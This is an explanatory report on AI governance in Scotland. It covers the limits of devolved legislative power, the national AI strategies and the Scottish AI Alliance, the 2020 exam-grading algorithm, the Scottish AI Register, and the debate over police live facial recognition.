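# AI policy in Scotland: the national strategies, the Scottish AI Alliance and the limits of devolved power

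## What Scotland can decide about AI, and the research it builds on

Scotland is a country of about 5.5 million people within the United Kingdom. It has had its own parliament since 1999, known as Holyrood after the part of Edinburgh where it sits. Its members, called MSPs, make law on subjects such as health, education and policing. The UK Parliament at Westminster keeps power over the rest, including most of the law that touches computing. The Scottish Government published its first AI strategy in 2021. The Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the government and The Data Lab (Scotland's publicly funded innovation centre for data and AI), delivered it. The government published a second strategy in March 2026, which a national programme called AI Scotland is delivering. Scotland has also had a public register of AI systems, a long argument about facial recognition in policing, and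 several proposals for data centres. How far Scotland can take any of this depends on which parliament has the power to act.

### Reserved and devolved powers

The division comes from the *Scotland Act 1998*, and it works by subtraction. Schedule 5 to the Act lists the subjects on which only Westminster may legislate, called reserved matters. Anything absent from the list is devolved, meaning that Holyrood can make law on it. The list has no entry for artificial intelligence, so anyone who wants to know which parliament governs a particular use of AI has to look up the subject that the use falls under. For the subjects that matter most, the schedule as it stood in August 2026 gives this result:

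| Subject | Who makes the law | Basis in Schedule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Westminster | Section B2 |
| Intellectual property | Westminster | Section C4, except plant varieties |
| Product safety and liability | Westminster | Section C8, except food and farm products |
| Telecommunications, internet services, encryption | Westminster | Section C10 |
| Electricity generation, grids and supply | Westminster | Section D1 |
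| Policing | Holyrood | No entry, though national security is reserved (B8) |
| The health service | Holyrood | No entry, though regulation of the health professions (G2) and most medicines law (J4) are reserved |
| Education | Holyrood | No entry, though the UK research councils are reserved (C12) |
| Land-use planning | Holyrood | No entry |
| Economic development | Mostly Holyrood | Part III, paragraph 4, allows aid to business; control of harmful subsidies is reserved (C16) |

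Some subjects are partly reserved to Westminster and partly devolved. A company that wants to build a data centre needs planning permission under Scottish law and a grid connection under UK law. Equal opportunities law is reserved, but an exception lets Holyrood put extra equality duties on Scottish public bodies, as long as it doesn't change the Equality Act 2010. Public access to official information is also reserved, except for most information that Scottish public bodies hold. The reservation of "interception of communications" excludes surveillance that doesn't interfere with property, which could be relevant to street cameras.

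Many laws touch several subjects. Under section 29 of the Act, a court decides whether a provision relates to a reserved matter by looking at its purpose, having regard among other things to its effect in all the circumstances. A provision that relates to a reserved matter "is not law". The test applies to each provision separately, so one clause of a Scottish statute can fail while the others remain law.

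### A hospital buys a diagnostic AI

NHS Grampian, the health board for the Aberdeen area, has tested whether AI might replace one of the two people who normally read each breast X-ray. It worked with the University of Aberdeen and Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes the tool they tested, Mia. *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare in Scotland* (Heikkinen, 2024), a briefing for MSPs, explains who decides what when a hospital wants such software.

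Westminster sets the rules on whether the company may sell the tool. Diagnostic software counts as a medical device, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it under 2002 rules that put EU directives into UK law. Schedule 5 has no heading for medical devices, so the reservation most plausibly rests on the entry for product safety, which also covers the technical standards for products that the UK inherited from EU law. In mid-2024 the UK still accepted devices carrying the EU's CE mark, and planned to keep doing so until 2028 or 2030, depending on the type of device. The Scottish Government generally aims to keep Scots law aligned with EU law, but as Heikkinen points out, this policy covers only devolved areas, so it doesn't apply to medical devices.

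The patients' records are subject to data protection law, which is also reserved and which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office enforces across the UK. Westminster's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people a right to information and human review when an automated system makes a significant decision about them. Gibson, Macfie and Tariq (2026), in *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, ask how much review is enough, since a clinician who approves whatever the software recommends might still satisfy the statute. Clinicians answer to UK-wide professional regulators.

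The decision to buy, however, is a Scottish one. Each of the 14 territorial health boards is responsible for deploying AI in its own area. A board can take advice from the Scottish Health Technology Group, which assesses new technologies for the NHS, and a national fast-track scheme can spread a tool that has been shown to work. In May 2024, the Scottish Government put £1.2 million into a national roll-out of machine-learning software that schedules operating theatres. NHS Lothian had bought the software first, and the Group had evaluated it. Purchases follow Scottish procurement law, because public purchasing is not listed in Schedule 5 either. Holyrood could add conditions by statute. An obvious one is local testing, because a tool trained on images of patients elsewhere may need recalibration before it works properly on the population of north-east Scotland.

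If the software missed a tumour, a claim against its maker for a defective product would rest on reserved law, while a claim against the health board for negligence would rest on Scots private law. Holyrood can change Scots private law, but section 29 stops it from rewriting that law specially for reserved subjects. Heikkinen lists legal liability among the matters that remain ambiguous.

Money limits hospitals' use of AI at least as much as the law does. In its programme for 2021-22, the Scottish Government promised £20 million for an AI hub covering life science, the NHS and social care, but it later moved the resources elsewhere because of pressure on its budget. An award from NHS England funded the Aberdeen trial. In 2024 Scotland had no equivalent fund, and its government preferred to judge each technology on its merits, whether or not it used AI.

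### Can Scotland legislate on AI safety?

Scottish ministers have themselves encouraged the view that Scotland can't regulate AI. In a Holyrood debate on 1 June 2023, Richard Lochhead, then the innovation minister, said that the UK government controlled "most of these levers in terms of regulation". *Scotland's Innovation Minister Concerned Over UK AI Regulation Plans* (Carter) lists the areas he named: data protection, consumer protection, equality and human rights, employment, medical devices, telecommunications, financial services and self-driving cars. Schedule 5 of the Scotland Act 1998 does reserve nearly all of these to the UK Parliament. Human rights is the exception, since the Act bars Holyrood from breaching the European Convention on Human Rights but leaves it free to implement the Convention. Lochhead later wrote to the UK science secretary asking for a summit of the UK's four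 nations on AI (*Artificial intelligence*, 2023).

Retellings tended to turn "most of the levers" into all of them. FutureScot, a technology news site, reported Lochhead as saying that the Scottish Parliament has no jurisdiction over the regulation of AI. When the Green MSP Patrick Harvie later asked for a Scottish approach to the technology's "potentially 'catastrophic risks'", FutureScot again described AI as reserved to Westminster. In *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, Steel argues that because Scotland "cannot legislate AI safety", its government has fallen back on procurement and transparency, which he calls softer instruments than formal regulation. The 2021 strategy already included an action, reproduced on the Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 5* page, to identify the levers Scotland has, "such as funding and procurement", and where it would need to influence others.

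How far Steel is right depends on what "AI safety" covers. If it means rules for the companies that build general-purpose models, such as compulsory testing before release, he is right for practical purposes. The purpose of a Scottish Act of that kind would be the safety of a product, the safety of a service sold to consumers or the regulation of an internet service, all of which are reserved. Holyrood could not give Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the job of enforcing it, because Ofcom's functions are reserved too. Holyrood also cannot modify the UK Internal Market Act 2020, under which goods that are lawful to sell in one part of the UK are generally lawful to sell in the others.

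Much of what people fear from AI happens when a public body uses it on someone, and the Scottish Parliament can legislate on that use in devolved areas. It could require health boards to test and monitor diagnostic tools, or ban emotion-reading software from classrooms, because these would be laws about the health service and schools. It has already passed a similar law for the police. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created a commissioner who writes a statutory code on police use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

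Steel's contrast between legislation and the "softer" tools is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Holyrood can legislate on the softer tools. It makes the procurement law that Scottish public bodies follow. It could also very probably make the Scottish AI Register, the public list of AI systems in those bodies, a statutory duty, because the Act leaves it in charge of access to information they hold.

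The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* is more cautious than it needs to be on this reading of the Act. It refers to sectors where Scotland "may have greater latitude around regulation" and promises a review of whether devolved areas need their own safeguards. Gibson and colleagues, writing as law students on a summer programme, say without qualification that Scotland can regulate AI in devolved areas. They are right on the text of the Act, and ministers' caution is easier to explain by what happens to Scottish Bills that come close to the limits of devolved power.

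*How devolution works*, McKay's 2026 briefing for the Scottish Parliament, describes how a Bill can be challenged or blocked after MSPs pass it. The law officers of either government have four weeks to refer it to the UK Supreme Court, and UK law officers have referred three Bills since 2018. In those cases the court read Westminster's sovereignty broadly. Holyrood may amend or repeal UK statutes in devolved areas, but it may not make their effect depend on a decision by another body, such as Scottish ministers. Under section 35 of the Scotland Act, a UK minister can also block a Bill that is within Holyrood's powers if it would change the law as it applies to reserved matters and the minister has reasonable grounds to expect it to harm the way that law works. A minister has used this power once, in 2023, to block a Bill on gender recognition.

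For AI, the difficulty would lie in drafting. A Bill requiring hospitals to check an AI tool before using it appears to be within devolved powers. If the same Bill also regulated how the tool's maker may process patient data, it would enter the reserved area of data protection. A clause suspending the MHRA's approval until a Scottish agency agreed would be open to challenge on several grounds.

An order under section 30 of the Scotland Act 1998 can add to Holyrood's powers or cut them without new primary legislation, if both Houses at Westminster and the Scottish Parliament approve it. Westminster can also still legislate on devolved subjects, though by convention it does "not normally" do so without Holyrood's consent. That convention would apply to a UK-wide AI law that regulated how Scottish hospitals or police use AI. For now Scotland has no comprehensive AI statute, and the Act's limits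 on Holyrood's powers are only part of the reason.

### The research base

Research funding is split in the same way. Universities are devolved, but the Act reserves UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the UK's research councils and funds a large share of university science.

Donald Michie, who had worked on codebreaking alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, set up one of the world's first AI research groups at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. From 1969 his colleagues built a robot called Freddy. The later version, Freddy II, had a gripper above a movable table, television cameras pointed at the table, and a computer that controlled the system. An operator showed it the parts of a wooden toy car one by one, so that the program could store a description of each, and then taught it how the parts fitted together. Given a jumbled heap of parts, Freddy could then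 pick out the pieces it recognised, pull the heap apart when it recognised nothing, lay the pieces out and assemble the car largely by touch. Very few machines of the time could combine vision and handling to this degree.

The Science Research Council, which funded much of British AI, had meanwhile asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outside opinion. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He saw little value in the research meant to join them, especially building general-purpose robots. His main technical argument was that a program that searches through possibilities can cope with a toy world, but the number of possibilities grows rapidly as the world gets richer, and he thought researchers had no general answer to this. Michie and the American computer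 scientist John McCarthy argued against him in a televised debate the same year. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had ignored the field's own subject, the study of intelligence in its own right, and had judged it only by its use to engineers and biologists.

Lighthill had a point about the methods of the day, but his criticism led the council to cut its support. The Freddy project ended within a few years, and AI research shrank to a handful of British universities, including Edinburgh, until the UK government's Alvey programme brought back large sums in 1983. In the Scottish Government's 2026 strategy, Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at Edinburgh, writes of "world-leading excellence over the last 60 years" but complains that the world hardly notices it.

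Some of Edinburgh's best-known recent work is about how people ought to use AI. The university's Centre for Technomoral Futures, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor has led, brings ethics into the design and governance of new technology. Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) argues that current systems reflect the recorded human past, and that a society guided by them risks repeating it. She and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with computers, also direct BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a UK-wide programme worth about £16 million that aims to bring the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI. It works with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and society. BRAID is funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, under powers reserved to Westminster.

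AI research is widespread at the other universities. SICSA's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science* page reports that virtually all the institutions in SICSA, an alliance of Scottish computer science departments, do some. Heriot-Watt, on the edge of Edinburgh, is strong in robotics and hosts the National Robotarium, which it runs jointly with the University of Edinburgh. St Andrews has a long record in constraint programming, the branch of AI that finds solutions satisfying many conditions at once, as in timetabling. Aberdeen's part in the breast-screening trial grew out of its established research in medical imaging. The university also belonged to iCAIRD, a project on AI in diagnosis that ran from 2019 to 2023 with over £15 million of initial funding from UKRI and companies.

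Glasgow's clearest commercial success is Chemify, a spin-out that uses AI and robots to design and carry out chemical synthesis. According to the Scottish Government, it has created more than 180 skilled jobs and raised $50 million in its latest large funding round. The work closest to AI safety in the engineering sense is at Strathclyde, where the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has a data science and AI hub. The laboratory has developed a framework there for documenting an AI system's risks and measuring its trustworthiness throughout development. Developers have applied the framework to medical technology, autonomous systems and manufacturing.

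Chemify is something of an exception, since the Scottish Government itself judges that the country's research excellence "is not converting into economic impact at the scale it should". Much of the 2026 strategy responds to that problem.

Students have taken an interest in the more extreme risks of AI. Edinburgh and St Andrews have both had effective altruism societies. The effective altruism movement tries to work out where effort does the most good, and counts advanced AI among the gravest dangers. Edinburgh has also had a separate group focused on AI risks, AI Safety Hub Edinburgh.

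## 2020 to early 2026: exam grades, the first AI strategy and the public register

### The exam results of August 2020

On 19 March 2020, as the pandemic closed schools, the Scottish Government cancelled that year's national exams, which had run every spring since 1888. John Swinney, the deputy first minister and education secretary, asked the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), the public body that then ran the exams, to find another way of awarding grades that would keep them comparable with those of other years. This was difficult because teachers' estimates were far above any recent results. For Highers, the exams that matter most for university entry, teachers estimated that 88.8% of entries would receive grades A to C, compared with 74.8% in 2019.

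The SQA decided to adjust the estimates by computer. Priestley, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*, a review that ministers commissioned from the University of Stirling, describe the procedure. Simplified, it went like this:

1. Teachers put each pupil in one of 19 bands, finer than the usual grades, and ranked the pupils within each band.
2. For each course and grade, the SQA ranked schools by the share of their entries that had earned the grade in each year from 2016 to 2019. It cut the ranking into 20 levels.
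3. Each school got a permitted range for each grade, from two levels below its worst year to two levels above its best.
4. Where a school's estimates fell outside its range, a program moved grades until they fitted both the school's ranges and a set of national limits. It changed as few grades as it could and kept the teachers' rank order.

If teachers expected ten As in a class of 30 and the school's range allowed six, the four lowest-ranked of the ten would drop to a B. If that made too many Bs, the lowest-ranked pupils with Bs would drop to a C. The education magazine Tes reported that the program did not use these pupils' earlier exam results, although the SQA had asked teachers to consider them in their estimates. A school that had never entered anyone for a course kept its estimates unchanged.

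People at the SQA and its contractors wrote the rules, and the program used mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method that companies also use to plan production. None of this was machine learning, because the program didn't learn from examples how to predict a grade.

The results came out on 4 August. The SQA had changed 133,762 of about 511,000 estimates, or 26%, according to its *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results* (2020). It lowered 124,564 and raised the other 9,198. Nearly all moved by a single grade, but 45,454 entries fell from an A, B or C to a D or no award.

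The cuts were deepest for pupils from poor areas. The SQA's *2020 Alternative Certification Model* (2020), its equality assessment, gives the share of Higher entries at grades A to C by the deprivation of the pupil's postcode:

| | Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 65.3% | 81.7% | 16.4 |
| 2020 teachers' estimates | 85.1% | 91.5% | 6.4 |
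| 2020 results after adjustment | 69.9% | 84.6% | 14.7 |

The adjustment took 15.2 percentage points off the most deprived group and 6.9 off the least deprived. The SQA could still correctly say that poorer pupils had done better than in 2019 and that the gap had narrowed. But pupils were comparing their grades with what they believed their teachers had estimated, and the gap in the final results was more than double the gap in the teachers' estimates.

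Priestley and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Schools in poor areas had lower results in the past, so a strong pupil at one of them could lose a grade because of how earlier year groups had done. Teachers also tend to overestimate the grades of lower-attaining pupils, whose results are harder to predict, and these schools have more such pupils. The statistician Guy Nason, in an analysis covered by Tes (2020), objected in principle to a system in which a pupil's grade could change because of how others at the same school had done. In a normal year, other pupils affect someone's grade only loosely, through grade boundaries set for the whole country.

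In July, Johann Lamont, an MSP, forwarded Swinney a warning about this from constituents. Directors of education had offered to check a first draft of the grades for patterns that seemed wrong, but the SQA declined on the grounds that it could be unfair. It relied instead on free appeals to correct individual mistakes. The Stirling review criticised this approach for taking too little account of the strain on pupils and the university places they might miss while they waited.

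Pupils protested in Glasgow, and ministers gave way a week after the results. In his statement to Holyrood on 11 August (*Deputy First Minister*, 2020), Swinney apologised to the nearly 76,000 candidates who had lost at least one grade. He withdrew every downgraded award and ordered the SQA to reissue it based solely on teachers' judgement, while pupils whose grades had gone up kept them. He still thought grade inflation was a reasonable concern, but had come to think it mattered less than the risk that young people, particularly from working-class homes, would conclude that "the system is against you". The change raised the pass rate for Highers to 89.2%, according to the provisional figures he gave that day.

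Priestley's team had neither the SQA's code nor its pupil data, and recommended independent research with access to both.

### The 2021 strategy and the Scottish AI Alliance

The Scottish Government had promised an AI strategy in 2019, before the exam dispute, and published it in March 2021 as *Trustworthy, Ethical and Inclusive*. The strategy adopted the five non-binding AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. It also adopted guidance on AI and children from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which few other national strategies had done.

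Most of the strategy's actions aimed to build capacity and trust. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 8* page lists several for the public sector, including a register of "trusted algorithms", a charter for public-sector AI with a way for the public to comment, common data standards and more inventive procurement. The strategy also promised a playbook for organisations starting out with AI and a yearly progress report.

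The Alliance was responsible for carrying out the strategy. From August 2021, a small team inside The Data Lab, part of the University of Edinburgh, did the daily work alongside AI policy officials from the Scottish Government. A Leadership Group of outside experts and officials led delivery. The Alliance could advise, teach and bring people together, but it wasn't a regulator.

The Scottish AI Alliance's *SAIA 5 Year Report* (2026) counts three national Scottish AI Summits between 2022 and 2024, with over 1,000 attendees in all, and four regional ones with over 400. It also counts more than 300 speaking engagements and 46 podcast episodes. The Scottish AI Playbook, a website of plain guidance for businesses and other organisations, took its final form in October 2024. People had downloaded its main guide 642 times by the following year. The Alliance's team found that small firms didn't know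 where to get help, so it made a directory of organisations that offered it. In 2025 the Alliance held two People's Panels, where members of the public discussed AI in health care and AI's effect on the climate.

These figures count activity and don't show whether anyone understood AI better or used it differently afterwards. The closest to a measured effect is the completion rate for Living with AI, a free online course for people with no technical background. About 34% of learners finished it, compared with an industry average that the Alliance puts at about 13%. That is a good result, though it measures persistence more than learning. It is less clear how many people took the course. In 2025 the Alliance reported over 1,500 individual learners. Its final report says that more than 17,000 people "have access" to the course through 17 partner organisations, which doesn't mean that they took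 it. The Data Lab's *Scottish AI Alliance* (2026) gives a similar figure, 16,000, but describes them as learners "reached".

The final report also credits the Alliance with helping to move AI in Scotland from a niche topic to something widely understood and used. Much the same has happened in countries with no such body since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it is unclear how much the Alliance contributed.

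A review in 2023-24 could have led to better evidence. Lochhead, the innovation minister, commissioned it in June 2023 because generative AI had changed the field so much since the strategy came out. The resulting report, the Scottish AI Alliance's *Advancing AI for Scotland* (2024), calls itself an independent review, but volunteers from the Alliance's own Leadership Group conducted it with support from government officials. They recommended keeping the 2021 vision. They also wanted the Alliance to measure public attitudes regularly, perhaps through an "AI Trust Index", because there was little data on what people in Scotland thought. They proposed building up a few existing strengths in AI, using public-sector projects to train people and recruiting "AI Champions" from every sector, and they supported investment in supercomputers and energy-efficient data centres. The Alliance's final report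 doesn't mention a trust index.

The Alliance's work and the five-year strategy both ended in March 2026, and AI Scotland took over delivery under the strategy's successor. In the final report, Steph Wright, who led the Alliance, and Jeremy Darot, the government's head of AI, write that the national effort had shifted towards adoption, scale and economic potential. They call this "a reordering of priorities" rather than a rejection of ethics, and they ask who the growth will be for.

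### Children's rights

The Alliance spent three years consulting children about AI, working with the Children's Parliament, a children's rights organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Over 140 children in the last three years of primary school, roughly aged 9 to 11, took part in workshops, online sessions and practical "missions" on how AI affected their rights. In 2024-25 the participants came from six schools in places as different as Shetland and Glasgow.

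The children concentrated on what worried them most, including bias, safety, the use of AI in education and how young people should learn about it. This work led to twelve calls to action for decision makers to develop and use AI in ways that protect children's rights. The children presented their findings at two of the national summits. In the last phase, they made videos explaining AI to other children. Adults on the project wrote a teaching pack and a guide for people who work in AI.

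Children who join a long project aren't a representative sample, and the organisers wanted considered opinions more than a poll. A separate national survey on AI and education drew over 1,200 responses. Scottish AI Alliance (2025) says the project has "started to influence" policy in the third sector but gives no example. Its final report says more than 120,000 children "have benefited" from the teaching pack, but The Data Lab says only that the resources reach "up to" that number.

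The calls have no legal force, but the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has had some since July 2024. The UNCRC (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act 2024 makes it unlawful for a public body to act incompatibly with the Convention's requirements as the Act sets them out, and lets people take a body that does so to court. A public body that used AI in a way that discriminated against children could face a claim under the Act.

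The duty has a large gap, however, because it covers what a body does under Scottish legislation but not what it does under an Act of the UK Parliament, even on a devolved subject. MSPs had passed a broader version in 2021, but the UK Supreme Court ruled that parts of it went beyond Holyrood's powers. The Scottish Government then narrowed the duty to protect the new version from challenge.

Many devolved services still operate under old Westminster statutes. Councils provide schooling largely under the Education (Scotland) Act 1980, so the duty could well not cover a council's choice of AI tool for its classrooms. The SQA's main functions came from another Westminster statute, the Education (Scotland) Act 1996, so the duty probably would not have covered the 2020 exam adjustment either. It is more likely to cover Qualifications Scotland, the SQA's replacement, because Holyrood created that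 body by its own Act in 2025.

### The Scottish AI Register

The register of algorithms that the strategy promised began in 2021, when the government asked companies how citizens could trust in, and have agency over, the public sector's use of AI. It asked through CivTech, its programme for finding new technical answers to public-sector problems. Saidot, a Finnish start-up, won the work and built the Scottish AI Register, which opened in March 2023. Saidot later kept the contract to maintain the register.

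A full entry explains what a system does, why the organisation wants it, how it works and what data it uses, including any personal data. It also covers who is accountable, how the organisation has assessed the risks and possible bias, where a human checks the output, and how someone can challenge a decision. The Register is meant to cover each system from the first idea to retirement, and the public can submit questions. A private section guides staff through the same issues while they are designing a system.

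The register opened with two entries. One came from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which decides whether a child at risk should go before a children's hearing. It was exploring whether AI could help schedule hearings, answer questions or even support decisions. The other was Connecting You Now, a service meant to make public services easier for disabled people to use. Its product manager, Jora Gill, said in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches* that the section on risk had made the team think hard about bias in its data.

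Registration was voluntary at first. In March 2024 the Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that every public-sector project using AI would have to register, in phases, beginning with the government's own departments. Lochhead's later claim that Scotland was the first country in the world to mandate such a register is overstated. The Netherlands already had a national register, which it planned to make mandatory from 2025. Two years after the announcement, the Alliance still described the Scottish requirement as covering the government and its core agencies, and most councils and health boards had yet to be included.

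Ministers impose the requirement, and neither the announcement nor the government's later account cites a statute or a penalty for failing to register. Ministers can easily give orders to their own departments, but councils have their own elected leaders, which may be one reason to introduce the requirement in phases.

UK Government departments publish details of the algorithms they use on a separate template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Scottish Government says that the Register complements it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Universal Credit in Scotland, reports under the UK standard, while a Scottish agency uses the Register. The UK standard applies to any algorithm, AI or not, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The Scottish Register covers AI, including tools that only staff use. The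 SQA's exam procedure would clearly have qualified for a register of "trusted algorithms", the strategy's phrase, but it is debatable whether it would belong on a register of AI systems.

The Register held 22 entries by 2025, and the Alliance's final report in March 2026 gave the number only as "20+". That is very few for a country's public sector. Part of the explanation may be an exception in the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. The reply says that public bodies must record systems still under development and AI use that is "not being centrally delivered". It doesn't define that phrase, but the natural reading is that it leaves out tools a central team supplies across the organisation, such as a general chatbot or writing assistant. ScotRedact, which finds personal information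 in documents so that staff can remove it, might be another example, since a central team has deployed it across the Scottish Government.

The exception is hard to reconcile with a promise to register all use of AI, and it could cover the tools that most staff use. According to the same reply, the government has no other central list of its AI systems, so anything left off the Register may not be on any public list. Lochhead (2026) told a Holyrood committee that the Register gave "the best overview" of AI use inside the government, which may well be true because there is no other central list.

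The Register was meant to build public trust. In the Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*, a commitment under an international scheme for more open government, officials explain that people are often less afraid of AI itself than of its use without their knowledge. The Register's website had drawn only about 8,500 visits by 2025, so it probably hasn't changed many minds so far.

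Trust seems to be low among public servants too, judging by a recent survey. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Using it, not trusting it*, reports a survey of 130 public-sector staff by the news site Futurescot, published in November. On average, they rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10. Nearly nine in ten worried about it making things up, and almost three-quarters lacked confidence that current regulation could manage it responsibly. The sample is tiny for a workforce of over half a million, and the score measures trust in the technology, whereas the Register is meant to build trust in how government uses it. The survey is more useful as evidence of which tools staff use. Of the 98 respondents who used approved AI at work, 94 used Microsoft Copilot, the kind of office assistant that a department could treat as "centrally delivered" and leave off the Register.

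## 2020 to 2026: whether the police may use live facial recognition

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces on a live camera feed with a list of people the police want to find. Several forces in England and Wales use it in public places. Police Scotland does not, although its ten-year strategy of 2017 aimed to introduce it by 2026. Because policing is devolved, Holyrood could pass a law that permits, restricts or bans LFR. It has not passed one, and ministers say the choice belongs to the chief constable.

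### How LFR works

The Justice Sub-Committee on Policing's *Facial recognition* (2020), the report of an inquiry by MSPs, describes how live facial recognition works. A camera films people as they pass. Software detects faces from features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and turns each face into a template, a set of measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the cheekbones. It compares the template with those of people on a watchlist that the police have compiled from photographs. If the closest match passes a set similarity threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

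A low threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist, but it also flags more strangers who look like them. In a test published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory measured both effects in the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. At a threshold of 0.6 on the software's scale, the system picked out 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. It raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 of the other passers-by when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and for about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

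If 50,000 people walked past the cameras on their way into a football match, the police should expect, at those rates, about eight false alerts with the larger watchlist and about one with the smaller. A looser threshold that made false alerts ten times as common would produce about 80 with the larger watchlist. A stricter threshold that made them a tenth as common would produce about one, but the system would miss more wanted people. Scarves, hats and bad light would probably also make it miss more people than it did in the test.

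The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 20 people on the larger watchlist turned up, the police would get about 18 correct alerts and eight false ones. If only two turned up, they would get about two correct alerts and still eight false ones, so 80% of the alerts would be wrong even though the software was working as well as before.

### The inquiry of 2019-20

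The MSPs took evidence between October 2019 and February 2020. They had reason to be wary because Police Scotland had recently trialled "cyber kiosks", machines that search the contents of mobile phones, without telling the public or first assessing the effect on human rights. It then had to delay introducing them while it dealt with the objections.

Witnesses included academics, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Scottish Human Rights Commission and two campaign groups, Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group. The police and the Scottish Police Authority (SPA), the public body that oversees them, also gave evidence. Several witnesses wanted a moratorium. Even Duncan Sloan, who spoke for Police Scotland, thought the technology had "a long way to go" and told the MSPs that the force would welcome a legal framework.

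Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch cited an "inaccuracy rate" of 98% for the Metropolitan Police's system and 91% for the one in South Wales. These were the shares of alerts that turned out to be wrong, not the shares of all scanned faces that the software misread. As the football example shows, the share of wrong alerts can be high simply because few wanted people walk past. Still, by Ferris's account, scanning roughly half a million faces in South Wales had led to only 30 arrests.

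Anna Bobak, a researcher at the University of Stirling, explained that facial recognition software trained mostly on pictures of white men will be more accurate for white men. The police can't correct this bias themselves, because the supplier controls the algorithm and may treat it as a trade secret. The Justice Sub-Committee on Policing concluded that live facial recognition was "not fit for use" by Police Scotland, and that nothing could justify investing in technology with known racial and gender bias and "unacceptably high levels of inaccuracy". The sub-committee welcomed the force's assurance that it had no plans to introduce the technology at that time.

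Much of this is out of date since the 2023 test. One false alert per 6,000 passers-by is hard to call unacceptably high, particularly if an officer checks each alert. The evidence on bias is less complete. The software wrongly flagged black people more often at thresholds below 0.6. At 0.6 or higher, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups, but there were so few false alerts that the test could have missed a real difference. A force relying on this result would have to keep its threshold high and keep checking for bias.

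The legal objections have held up better. When the MSPs reported, the High Court had recently ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police was using LFR lawfully, under its general common-law powers together with data protection and human rights law. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in August 2020. It held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force's data protection assessment was flawed and that the force hadn't done enough to check the software for bias. The decision doesn't bind Scottish courts, but they would probably give it weight, since the same human rights convention and much the same data protection and equality law apply in Scotland.

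The MSPs also heard that the police could not realistically rely on consent, since nobody can opt out of a camera in the street. Under data protection law, the police would instead have to show that the scanning was "strictly necessary", which Ken Macdonald of the Information Commissioner's Office called "a very high bar". The Sub-Committee considered the use of LFR on people at peaceful protests, concerts or sporting events neither necessary nor proportionate. Better software would not remove that objection, because even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan everyone to find a few people.

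### The Biometrics Commissioner and the Code of Practice

The Sub-Committee asked for a new Scottish Biometrics Commissioner to examine any plan for live facial recognition before the Scottish Police Authority approved it. Holyrood passed the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act in March 2020, and Brian Plastow became the first commissioner in April 2021. His statutory code took effect on 16 November 2022.

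The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Code of Practice* (2022) binds Police Scotland, the SPA and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner, who investigates complaints and serious incidents involving the police. It governs how they collect, keep, use and destroy biometric data. Its 12 principles cover lawful authority, necessity, proportionality, public safety, ethical behaviour, human rights, accountability, equality, and the protection of children and vulnerable adults. They also encourage scientific progress, promote technology that protects privacy, and require the police to keep data only for periods that the law authorises.

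Anyone whose biometric data one of these bodies holds can complain to the commissioner about a breach. He can demand information, and he must publish a report on any breach that isn't minor. He can also issue a compliance notice that sets out what the body must do. If it ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse, he may report it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. For LFR, complaints would be the weak point, because people who walk past a camera may never find out that it scanned their faces, whereas people who are arrested know that the police have photographed them.

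In October 2025 the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported no breaches in almost three years and more than 300,000 custody episodes. Plastow, the commissioner, had received six complaints, four of them actually about biometric data, and had upheld none. He had issued no compliance notices and only one demand for information, about the police storing biometric data on a large commercial cloud service.

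This is a good record, but the checks behind it relied heavily on the police's own account. In the first year, each body answered 64 questions about itself, and the commissioner's office reviewed the evidence and interviewed senior staff. In the second year, the commissioner asked the bodies to reconsider their earlier answers and send a letter of assurance. He also separately reviewed particular subjects, such as the data police take from children. Since Police Scotland wasn't using LFR, the record can't show how well the Code would control it.

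The Code also does not cover UK-wide forces that operate in Scotland. If the British Transport Police used LFR at a station in Glasgow, Plastow would have no authority over it, although UK data protection law would still apply. The same is true of the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime.

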